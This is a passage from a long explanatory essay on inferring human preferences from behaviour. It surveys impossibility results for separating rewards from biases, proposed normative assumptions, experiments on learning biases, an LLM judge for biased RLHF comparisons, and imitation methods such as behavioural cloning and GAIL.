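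How much Proposition 7 shows also depends on the size of its constant, c. The number of pairs "among the simplest" grows exponentially with c, so being one of them means little if c is large. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, asked for an upper limit on c after reading an earlier draft (NeurIPS, 2018). The published paper gives no limit and requires only a c that "we feel is intuitively low enough".

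### Conjecture 9

Neither proposition rules out that the sensible pair is simpler still. If it were the shortest, even by a few bits, a simplicity prior would favour it over any single rival. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, their Conjecture 9, that the decomposition people would endorse is not close to the minimum. They doubt that anyone could easily define "the decomposition people would endorse" without already having solved the problem. They don't prove the conjecture, but they offer three kinds of support for it.

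The first is the amount of detail in human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition has to specify the size of the effect for every product and person, and do the same for every other bias. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because no action is a mistake under the first two and every action is a mistake under the third.

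A post by Armstrong, *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, illustrates how this detail can go beyond behaviour. A man bids for chocolate after an announcer mentions either 60 or 0 and describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). He bids €50 after "60, sweet", €30 after "0, sweet", €40 after "60, sour" and €20 after "0, sour". Six accounts of him fit these bids exactly:

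| Chocolate he prefers | Why the number affects his bid | Why the word affects his bid |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | It doesn't |
| Milk | He enjoys naming a price near it | It doesn't |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | He enjoys naming a price near it | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | The word changes how much he enjoys the chocolate |
| Dark | He enjoys naming a price near it | The word changes how much he enjoys the chocolate |

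Choosing one of six equally likely accounts takes about 2.6 bits of information (log₂ 6) that the bids don't contain. Further experiments, such as letting the man choose the number himself, could help, but Armstrong argues that we can interpret the results only by assuming things about people, such as that they want to keep their money and are fairly good at doing so.

The second kind of support is that people disagree about what is rational. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's judgements of their own values can also depend on the order of the questions. A decomposition therefore contains information about whose judgement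 it reflects and when that person made it.

This argument is weaker than it looks because a system doesn't need one particular decomposition. Singling out one of a million acceptable decompositions would take about 20 bits, but together they would have as much prior probability as one decomposition that was 20 bits shorter. Disagreement among judges makes each acceptable decomposition more complex, but it also increases the number of acceptable decompositions.

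The third kind of support is that nobody has found a simple rule for inferring people's wants from their behaviour, although philosophers and economists have tried for a long time. Economists' theory of revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, and it works by assuming that people are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these failures indicative but not a proof.

### Kokotajlo's reply

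In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Occam's razor might be sufficient. He accepted that the degenerate pairs are simple but found little support for Conjecture 9. A degenerate pair has to contain the policy, and the shortest way to write down the policy might be to apply the sensible planner to the sensible reward function. The sensible pair would then be a few bits shorter than any degenerate pair built from it. Kokotajlo called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis.

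The hypothesis is compatible with everything in the previous section about the complexity of bias. If a person's behaviour is extremely complex, the sensible pair can be just as complex and still be the shortest description of it. Even a length of a billion bits would not count against the sensible pair unless a shorter program produced the same behaviour.

Armstrong answered that the sensible pair determines more than the policy, because it also fixes how large a mistake the person makes in each state. A program for the pair must therefore be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both the behaviour and the mistakes. He compared this to compressing pictures, where a file with two pictures is larger than a file with only the first, unless there is a simple way to derive the second from the first. Nobody has found a simple way to derive people's mistakes from their behaviour,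 and he took this as evidence that there is none.

Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, and I think he was right. If the shortest program for the behaviour already consists of the sensible planner and reward function, the mistakes follow from it with almost no added length. Whether it does depends on how human behaviour arises, and neither side had evidence that could settle that question.

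His other objection was that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and that division also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the "law" a list of everything that ever happens. This fits all observations, but it would give absurd answers about what might have been. A system using that law would predict the same history even if someone had posted nuclear launch codes online. Kokotajlo argued that if Occam's razor can exclude such laws, it may be able to exclude degenerate planners too.

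Armstrong thought the two cases were different. Physicists with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything and would be finished, whereas someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide what that person wants. In another post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he notes that the relative probability of two theories with identical predictions never changes and doesn't matter in practice, since either will do for making predictions. But two reward functions with identical predictions can require opposite actions from a helper. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes the more general point that the relevance of Occam's razor to policy choices and other decisions "is not evident".

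Kokotajlo's launch codes example shows that physicists need more than predictions of what actually happens. But physicists can test one set of laws on many initial conditions, and a law that lists a single history fails in the next experiment. To test a planner in the same way, a researcher would have to give one person many different reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues attempted something like this when they measured β by giving people known goals, but such a test works only if people adopt the goals they are given.

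Kokotajlo didn't believe his own hypothesis. He expected the simplest account of a person to have many components rather than two, and people would still have to debate which were wants and which were defects. The chocolate bids are a small example of this problem, because moving the effect of the number from the planner to the reward function hardly changes the length of the description.

He did give one case where simplicity seems to help. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, publicly, and to ineffective charities. We could suppose that he cares and has a separate bias for each of these habits, or that he wants to look as if he cares. Most people would find the second account more convincing because it is simpler. Simplicity thus helps us compare accounts that already treat the man as a recognisable person, but we impose that condition before we measure how simple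 each account is.

Armstrong thought that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that other pairs, almost as bad, would take their place. Excluding those would require more information, and the researchers would end up specifying the sensible pair by hand.

### Do human values have a compact structure?

The case for Conjecture 9 depends partly on the idea that human values are a long, irregular list. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that they aren't. Many wants are instrumental, meaning that people have them because they expect satisfying them to serve more basic wants. For example, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even though we have never seen him near one, because we know that he values his health.

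In his formula, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus its expected effect on other outcomes x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) is the expected value connected with x if o happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if it has no intrinsic value. Her dislike of flu lets a system infer that she wants the vaccination, and her getting vaccinated lets it infer that she wants to avoid flu.

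If de Font-Reaulx is right, a short list of basic wants and a model of the person's beliefs could generate a very large number of preferences, so the sensible pair would be shorter than it seems. This gives the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis some support but doesn't establish it, because the same list and model would also shorten the program for the person's behaviour, and with it every degenerate pair built from that program.

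The structure doesn't exclude the negated twin either. The formula only adds and averages values, so reversing the sign of every basic value reverses all the others. If Miriam wanted to catch flu and always chose the option she valued least, she would value the vaccination at −15 and still get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx wanted to show how a system can extend inferred values to new situations, not to solve this problem, and he assumes that people generally act to get what they want.

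He also leaves open what a system should do when a want depends on a false belief, as with someone who values smoking only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. For the misinformed smoker described earlier, the formula gives smoking a positive value if calculated from his own beliefs and a negative one if calculated from the facts. Both calculations use the same basic values, so preferring compact values gives a helper no reason to choose one over the other.

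## Learning the noise model with added assumptions

People routinely distinguish what someone wants from the mistakes they make, even though behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to do so. When someone pushes a door marked "pull", most onlookers conclude that she wants to get through and has misread the sign. The impossibility results apply to onlookers too, so they can agree only because they share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

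### Normative assumptions

Normative assumptions are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People don't learn these beliefs from observation. "Few people want to catch flu" is an assumption about rewards, and "people usually choose things they expect to like" is one about planners. Together they rule out the twin who wants flu and gets vaccinated because she always picks what she values least.

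Children can learn to recognise human biases from adults who tell them that someone "forgot" or "gave in", but they have to trust that the adults apply those words correctly, because the behaviour alone can't confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a system infer the rest from data.

In an early forum comment, the AI researcher Rohin Shah proposed candidate assumptions, such as that people plan hierarchically, breaking a large task into smaller ones, or that they do as well as their limited resources allow. Shah found both unsatisfying as descriptions of real people. He also suggested an intuitive test, which counts something as a bias if the person would be happy to lose it. Under this test, smoking is a bias for the tempted smoker but not for the contented one. But a person might also be glad to lose a real want, such as a taste for expensive wine.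 A system that uses the test also has to assume that what people say about their habits is more reliable than the habits themselves.

### Reading the decision process

How a person reaches a decision may also be evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent, Bob, has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She must either fold or call, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

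She calls, and there are two explanations. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action in this hand.

Now suppose she is a computer program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Armstrong and Mindermann think the first version clearly wants money and the second clearly wants Bob.

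They add that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A human brain has no variable names, so someone would first have to find out which activity represents the chance of winning. Even with every variable correctly labelled, some ambiguity remains, because the second version also fits a player who wants money but reliably does the opposite of what would earn it. We reject that reading because we assume people try to get what they want. Inspecting the process therefore reduces the need for normative assumptions but doesn't remove it.

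### Two ways to learn a planner

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn a demonstrator's biases from data with only a few added assumptions. The paper gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A system that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

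Their first assumption is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Taken literally, this rules out nothing, because a planner can contain a separate rule for every environment. In a podcast interview, Shah told Filan (2020) that the assumption really means that one reasonably simple planner covers all the environments. The researchers used the same neural network for every map and relied on such networks' tendency to learn simple patterns. Like any preference for simplicity, this still allows a planner that minimises the reversed reward.

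They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

- **Known rewards.** The system knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks.
- **Near-optimality.** The demonstrator's planner is close to the best one.

Both versions need a planner that a computer can adjust gradually. On a small map, the standard way to find the best policy is value iteration. Each round sets the value of every square to the highest total that one move can give, adding the move's reward to the value of the square where it ends. The effect of a reward therefore spreads one square per round. A value iteration network imitates ten of these rounds with ten neural network layers. It learns from data how moves work, so it can also represent a planner that models moves incorrectly.

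Because the network is differentiable, a computer can calculate how a small change to any part of it would alter the predicted actions. It can then improve the predictions by adjusting the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

When the rewards of some tasks are known, the method first fits the planner to those tasks, then freezes the planner and fits the rewards of the remaining tasks. Reddy and colleagues used the same approach for beliefs about how the world responds, but here the planner can learn other kinds of bias too.

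Without known rewards, the method has four steps:

1. Simulate a perfect demonstrator on random maps with random rewards.
2. Train the planner to imitate this perfect demonstrator.
3. Freeze the planner and fit rewards to the real demonstrator's behaviour.
4. Adjust the planner and the rewards together until they predict that behaviour as well as possible.

The method implements the near-optimality assumption only by starting training from a perfect planner. Training makes small changes to that planner, so it is unlikely to produce one that always picks the worst option. Filan objected that the strength of the assumption then depends on incidental choices, such as how long training runs. Shah agreed that a direct penalty for moving away from the perfect planner would be easier to control.

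### The test on simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes failed and sent the demonstrator sideways. Each of the 8,000 demonstrations was a complete policy for one grid. The known-rewards method received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

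The simulated demonstrators were a perfect planner and five biased ones: a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a planner with a short horizon, one overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one underconfident. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule, making twelve in all.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate either a perfect or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, then held it fixed while inferring rewards. They also tried an exact planner, which calculates near-perfect plans instead of learning to approximate them. They scored each method by finding the best policy for the inferred rewards and measuring the true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

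The table averages the published figures over demonstrators. The last column shows how often each method predicted the demonstrator's action after the walls moved.

| Method | Reward, six noise-free demonstrators | Reward, six noisy demonstrators | Reward, all twelve | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% | 59% |
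| Learn from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Start near-optimal, adjust both together | 87% | 86% | 86.4% | 61% |
| Start near-optimal, adjust in turns | 84% | 86% | 85.0% | 61% |
| No near-optimal start, adjust both together | 3% | 3% | 2.6% | 69% |
| No near-optimal start, adjust in turns | −4% | −4% | −3.9% | 61% |
| Exact planner, assumed near-perfect | 96% | 48% | 71.9% | 24% |

Without the near-optimal start, planning with the inferred rewards earned about as much as planning with random rewards, as one would expect from the impossibility results. With either added assumption, the learned planners beat both fixed ones on average, mainly by avoiding bad failures. Assuming a perfect planner worked well only when the demonstrator was not noisy, and assuming Boltzmann rationality worked less well for demonstrators without noise.

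The last column is the best experimental evidence so far that a method can predict actions well and still infer rewards badly. The method that predicted actions most accurately, at 69%, had a reward score of only 2.6%. That score is exactly the same for all twelve demonstrators, so the published figures may contain an error. But the method that adjusted the planner and rewards in turns, without a near-optimal start, also predicted actions as well as the successful methods did, and its reward score was negative. A researcher who compared these methods only by their predictions would have had no reason to reject it.

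Known rewards helped less than Shah had expected. All of the advantage came from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, for which the known-rewards method earned about 99%, compared with 76% to 77% for the near-optimal start with joint adjustment. The near-optimal start did slightly better over the other ten demonstrators, at 88.4% compared with 87.7%. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because most of their demonstrators were close to optimal, which the known-rewards method did not exploit.

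### Does the pessimism fit the results?

These averages are more favorable than the abstract's conclusion that the benefit of learning the planner "is dwarfed by the loss" from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. The evidence for that conclusion comes only from the perfect demonstrator. With the exact planner, the inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards method and 86.2% for the near-optimal start.

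The 86.2% appears to come from the wrong column. In the text, the near-optimal method adjusts the planner and rewards together, but the full results list 88.5% for that method and 86.2% for adjusting them in turns. Swapped column labels are a less likely explanation, because adjusting in turns would then have the higher average, which contradicts the text. The error matters little because the gap to the exact planner is about ten points either way.

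A gap of ten or eleven points is comparable to the benefit of learning. Learning from known rewards beat the Boltzmann assumption by almost ten points on average and the assumption of a perfect planner by more than 22. The exact planner was also the correct model of the only demonstrator used in the comparison. Over all twelve demonstrators, it averaged 71.9%, well below both learning methods, because it failed on most of the noisy ones.

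The pessimism is justified for the noise-free demonstrators. For them the exact planner earned 96%, even though its assumptions were wrong for five of the six, and learning the bias brought no gain over assuming a perfect planner. An exact Boltzmann planner might also have done well on the noisy demonstrators, but Shah and colleagues didn't test one. Their results therefore support the narrower conclusion that learning the planner protects against choosing a badly wrong noise model, but loses about ten points when a simple model would have been nearly right. Part of that loss may come from the size of the network, because Shah told Filan that the network's planning horizon was probably too short to represent perfect planning.

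The test was also forgiving because, as Shah explained in the interview, the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A demonstrator who eventually reaches that square reveals it, even by a strange route. The results therefore show little about cases where a bias keeps someone from reaching what they want most.

### What the two assumptions would do with real people

The near-optimality assumption favours whichever explanation needs the smallest bias. Of the three smokers with identical behaviour, the contented one makes no systematic mistake, so a system that starts from a perfect planner will tend to infer that the man likes smoking. Likewise, it will tend to infer that the woman who eats donuts at two lunches out of three prefers donuts. The assumption excludes absurd planners but leads to the wrong answer when a bias is strong and consistent.

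Known rewards could correct this if researchers can find tasks in which they really know what someone wants. *Human irrationality* points out that an experimenter who asks people what they want, and then compares their answers with their behaviour, has already assumed that the answers are unbiased. If that assumption is wrong, the experimenter "would remain deluded" about what the people want.

Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one to someone who maximises average utility, which isn't true of money. This fixes the reward function in advance, but it assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly. If they overweight small chances, as prospect theory holds, the method assumes there is no bias where it might be meant to detect one.

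Both methods also need a bias to carry over from one task to another. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people have rules of thumb for particular domains. If someone is impatient about food but patient about money, a planner learned from her financial choices would lead to wrong inferences about her food preferences.

### Later work on learning biases

Researchers have since mostly narrowed what the system has to learn. Ghosal and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level*, applied the known-rewards idea to a single number, β. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* reverses the usual problem by treating the reward as known and estimating limits on a driver's attention. The driver should reach a goal while avoiding cones and parked cars, but may fail to notice things on the way.

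To compare this with ordinary IRL, the researchers used a model that assumes the driver has unlimited attention and allows unexplained bonuses for driving over patches of ice. They note that some sensible-looking reward function may always fit the behaviour well enough, even when the model of attention is wrong. For example, the fitted reward function could include a bonus for driving over ice that the driver had overlooked.

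Most IRL research still takes the noise model as given. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states that inferring the reward requires knowing the true relationship between the demonstrator's policy and reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* says that earlier attempts to learn people's errors treat their behaviour as fixed over time. A planner learned from someone's first month in a new job might therefore be wrong about how they behave in the second month.

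Shah also lost some enthusiasm for the project. By 2020 he mostly accepted that a noise model only needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, which Boltzmann rationality does. He still expected that inference based on it would confuse systematic mistakes with preferences. He was fairly confident that inferring a reward function from behaviour and then maximising it perfectly would not work, and he preferred assistants that stay uncertain and check with the people they help.

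### An AI judge of biased comparisons

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human error, so they might supply normative assumptions that a network trained from scratch lacks. Horter, Markham and colleagues use a language model this way in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Their method applies to the comparisons between two answers that developers use to train reward models.

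One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. People judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

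Their method gives each comparison its own rationality parameter:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a bias influenced the choice. θ is a threshold, k sets how sharply β changes around it, and the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. With these values, a comparison with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002. The system learns almost nothing from a choice when β is near zero, so the formula mostly either keeps a comparison or discards it, depending on whether the judge considers it biased.

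The judge rates the answer the person chose rather than the question, so a rater with statistical training who gets the Linda puzzle right still counts in full. In a test on the smaller dataset, rating only the chosen answers led to 54.6% correct responses, while rating only the questions led to 9.4%, no better than leaving β at 1.

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 usable questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated human raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the language model Mistral-7B.

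| Language model | Correct on CogBias | Correct on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% | about 10% |
| Trained with the judge's β | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Training on mostly biased labels almost eliminated correct answers with a fixed β, but improved the model with the judge's β. The improvement on BRU was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions, and 49.2% accuracy is no better than guessing between two possible answers. The CogBias result is much stronger, and it held at other levels of bias. With the judge's β, the model gave 82.7% correct answers when half the labels were biased and 53.5% when five in six were.

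The method works about as well as its judge recognises bias. For BRU the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which rated the biased answer as more biased in 98% of pairs. For CogBias it was a much smaller model, which did so in 82.2% of pairs. It reached that figure only after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse its ratings for the types it tended to get backwards. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias that this judge recognised over 85% of the time, and by at most one point on the four types where the judge did little better than chance.

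Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's ratings and calculated that the adjusted weights would still do more good than harm with a judge that was right only 57% of the time. A bias shared with the raters would be harder to handle than random noise, because the judge would repeatedly approve the same wrong answers and more comparisons wouldn't help. Horter and colleagues note that language models tend to pick up human biases, but they expect that recognising a bias is easier for a model than avoiding it.

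The judge introduces the normative assumption because it determines which choices count as mistakes. The researchers checked and tuned it against datasets that already specify the right answers. For the Linda problem, probability theory provides the standard, and few people would dispute it. The standard is less clear for the sunk cost fallacy. Someone who finishes a dull book because she has read half of it may be making an error, or she may value finishing what she starts. A judge that has learned to classify her choice as a fallacy will discard the evidence of that preference.

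The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer. Its defence is that the method reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That is reasonable for errors of logic, but it relies on psychologists' judgement of what is rational, which is itself a normative assumption. The paper's experiments measured correct answers to test questions, so they don't show whether the method recovers what any real person wants.

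### Large models of human choice

Another way to handle the variety of human biases is to train one large model on as many human choices as possible. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) with Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B. They described 160 psychological experiments in plain text and trained the model to predict the participants' responses. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

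In all but one experiment, Centaur was better than specialised psychological models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. On average (by geometric mean), it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models, one of which was based on prospect theory. It also did better in a three-option game that was not in its training data, giving people's choices a probability of 66%, against 38% for a specialised model.

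This is a large step towards the complete table of behaviour that Christiano imagined in the easy goal inference problem. As he argued, the main difficulty remains even with such a table. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur only to match responses, and that training does not separate what people wanted from the mistakes they made. A similar model trained on the three smokers would predict that each smokes on 95% of days, but its predictions would not show which of them to help.

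Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the inference that a model which reproduces human behaviour also shares the mechanisms behind it. This dispute matters for the poker player example because researchers could look inside Centaur for signs of what people are trying to achieve only if it reaches its predictions the way people reach their decisions.

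Centaur may be more useful as a source of noise models. Many psychological experiments give participants a goal, such as collecting treasure or points, so the data link a stated reward to the behaviour that followed. The known-rewards method needs this kind of data, and here there is far more of it than Shah and colleagues had. A system could describe a situation to Centaur under several possible reward functions, have it predict how people would act under each, and use the predictions as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Binz and colleagues did not try this. It would work only if the participants really wanted the points, and if people make the same kinds of mistakes in everyday decisions as in laboratory games.

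## Imitating behaviour without inferring a reward

If a system only has to act as the demonstrator would, it doesn't need to infer what she wants. Discriminative imitation therefore learns to reproduce her behaviour directly, without modelling how her wants produce it. One form, behavioural cloning, predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. The other, adversarial imitation, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the imitator's, and trains the imitator to fool the classifier.

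### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats a demonstration as a list of questions with answers. Each state the demonstrator was in is a question, and the action she took is the answer. Training adjusts the imitator's policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising

Σ log π(a | s), summed over all recorded pairs of state and action

If the smell of donuts draws the woman in on two lunches out of three, the highest-scoring policy is to go to the donut shop two-thirds of the time. Calculating this doesn't require a rationality parameter or a theory of temptation.

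The weakness of cloning is that small errors accumulate. If the imitator takes a wrong turn at 2% of corners, it has a 64% chance of going wrong at least once on a walk with 50 corners. After a wrong turn, it is on a street the woman never used, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make more mistakes. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, say that cloning therefore tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

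### Apprenticeship learning

Adversarial imitation avoids this problem by comparing whole stretches of behaviour. Its ancestor is an algorithm that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented as a use of IRL. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, w · φ(s), such as which lane a car is in. A policy's *feature expectations* are the average discounted totals of those features:

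μ(π) = average of Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)

The value of a policy is then w · μ(π). If the imitator's feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, both earn the same reward whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations are within distance ε of each other and w has length at most 1, the rewards differ by at most ε. The imitator can therefore match the demonstrator's performance without knowing her reward weights.

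The algorithm searches for such a policy as follows:

1. It starts with an arbitrary policy.
2. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and returns to step 2.

The imitator then picks a policy at random from the collection before each attempt, using probabilities that make the imitator's average features as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

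Abbeel and Ng describe step 2 as guessing the demonstrator's reward function, but point out that it is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to distinguish the demonstrator from the imitators. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano argues that the "reward function" is a classifier for human-like behaviour and need not represent what the person wants.

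The lunch example supports his reading. Let the two features be a donut lunch and a café lunch, and ignore discounting. The woman's averages are 2/3 for donuts and 1/3 for the café. If the algorithm starts with a policy that always goes to the café, she differs from that policy by sometimes having donuts, so the first "reward function" favours donuts. If it starts with a policy that always goes to the donut shop, the first "reward function" favours the café, even though her wants are the same. In both cases, the next policy always goes to the place the starting policy never visits, and a mixture of the two with donuts at two lunches out of three matches her averages exactly.

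Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. One style, "nasty", was to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm copied it. The measure of collisions was 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the imitation. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. That description implies no preference between the left and right lanes, yet the algorithm learned weights of −0.28 for the left and −0.51 for the right. Abbeel and Ng found that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but their theory guarantees only the imitation's performance.

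Christiano concludes that the method can never do better than the demonstrator and will reproduce every quirk that the features can measure, which is true of the mixture but not of every policy in the collection. Abbeel and Ng also let a designer inspect the collection and choose one policy, as they did in the driving tests. In the lunch example, the collection includes a policy that always goes to the café, which is better for the woman than her own behaviour. The algorithm doesn't identify this policy as better, so a designer would already have to know that the donuts were a mistake to choose it.

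### Fooling a classifier

Ho and Ermon replaced the weighted features with a neural network that can detect almost any difference between two patterns of behaviour. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), compares *occupancy measures*. The occupancy measure ρ(s,a) is how often a policy leads to state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. The classifier D(s,a) estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the imitator. Training looks for a balance between the two in the expression

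average of log D(s,a) over the imitator's behaviour + average of log(1 − D(s,a)) over the demonstrator's behaviour − λH(π)

Training the classifier raises this expression, and training the imitator lowers it. H(π) is the entropy of the imitator's choices, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of that entropy.

For a single state and action, the classifier's part of the expression is ρ_imitator × log D + ρ_demonstrator × log(1 − D). This is highest when

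D(s,a) = ρ_imitator(s,a) / (ρ_imitator(s,a) + ρ_demonstrator(s,a))

The imitator learns to minimise log D, so it moves towards actions that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. The table shows what the best classifier does at three stages of imitating the woman, with λ set to zero.

| Imitator's share of donut lunches | D for a donut lunch | D for a café lunch | The imitator moves towards |
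|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.60 | Donuts |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.23 | The café |

The process ends when the imitator gives in to temptation exactly as often as she does. The best classifier then outputs 0.5 for everything, so no change in the imitator's behaviour would lower its loss. In general, apart from a constant, the best classifier's score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a measure of difference that is zero only when they match. Each occupancy measure belongs to just one policy, so a match means the imitator has copied the demonstrator's policy.

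Because GAIL compares states as well as actions, an imitator that strays onto an unfamiliar street is easy to detect, and training teaches it to stay off that street. Unlike cloning, this requires practice in the environment. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. It matched the demonstrator in making a humanoid figure walk, where cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed less data on one task, moving a simple arm to a target. The demonstrators were programs already trained to do each task well, so the tests show that GAIL can copy good behaviour accurately, but they don't show what happens when the demonstrator makes mistakes.

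### What remains of the noise model

Ho and Ermon derived their method from maximum causal entropy IRL, which has its own noise model. They considered a system that infers a reward with that model and then trains a new policy on the reward, with the same entropy bonus. They proved that the new policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure if the reward can be any function of states and actions and nothing penalises complicated reward functions.

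From the woman's lunches, a system that uses the Boltzmann model infers that donuts are better by 0.69 if β is 1, or by 0.23 if β is 3, as calculated earlier. In both cases, an agent that chooses according to the model, with the same gap and β, picks donuts two times in three, as she does. Inference uses the noise model to get from choices to rewards, and planning uses it to get from rewards back to choices, so the two steps cancel even if the model is wrong about her. A system that maximised the inferred reward instead would eat donuts every day. Its regret would be 2.1 per lunch, compared with 1.4 for the imitator, so copying her is safer than interpreting her with the wrong noise model.

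The entropy term is the only part of the noise model left in the final objective, which *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes as the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus λH(π). If λ is 0.1, the imitator's share of donut lunches falls from 67% to 64%, because entropy favours an even split, whichever meal is the mistake. That happens to help the woman, but if someone gave in one time in three, the same term would make their imitator give in 36% of the time. In practice, GAIL has hardly any noise model, because Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in every task except the simple arm, where they found that 0.001 improved the result.

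GAIL also does not produce a reward function. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify it as an IRL method for this reason. Once the imitation is perfect, the best classifier gives the same output for every action, so it contains no information about what the demonstrator wants.

### Explaining behaviour and correcting it

Imitation doesn't require an explanation of behaviour. The contented, tempted and misinformed smokers all smoke on 95.3% of days, and an imitator of any of them will do the same without having to identify which one it is copying. The proofs that a noise model can't be selected from behaviour don't affect imitation, because every noise model that fits the behaviour leads to the same imitation.

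Imitation does not make it easier to correct behaviour. To help the tempted smoker quit while leaving the contented one alone, a system has to know which is which. If a designer deleted the donut lunches from the woman's records before training, the imitator would always go to the café, but choosing which lunches to delete means applying a noise model by hand.

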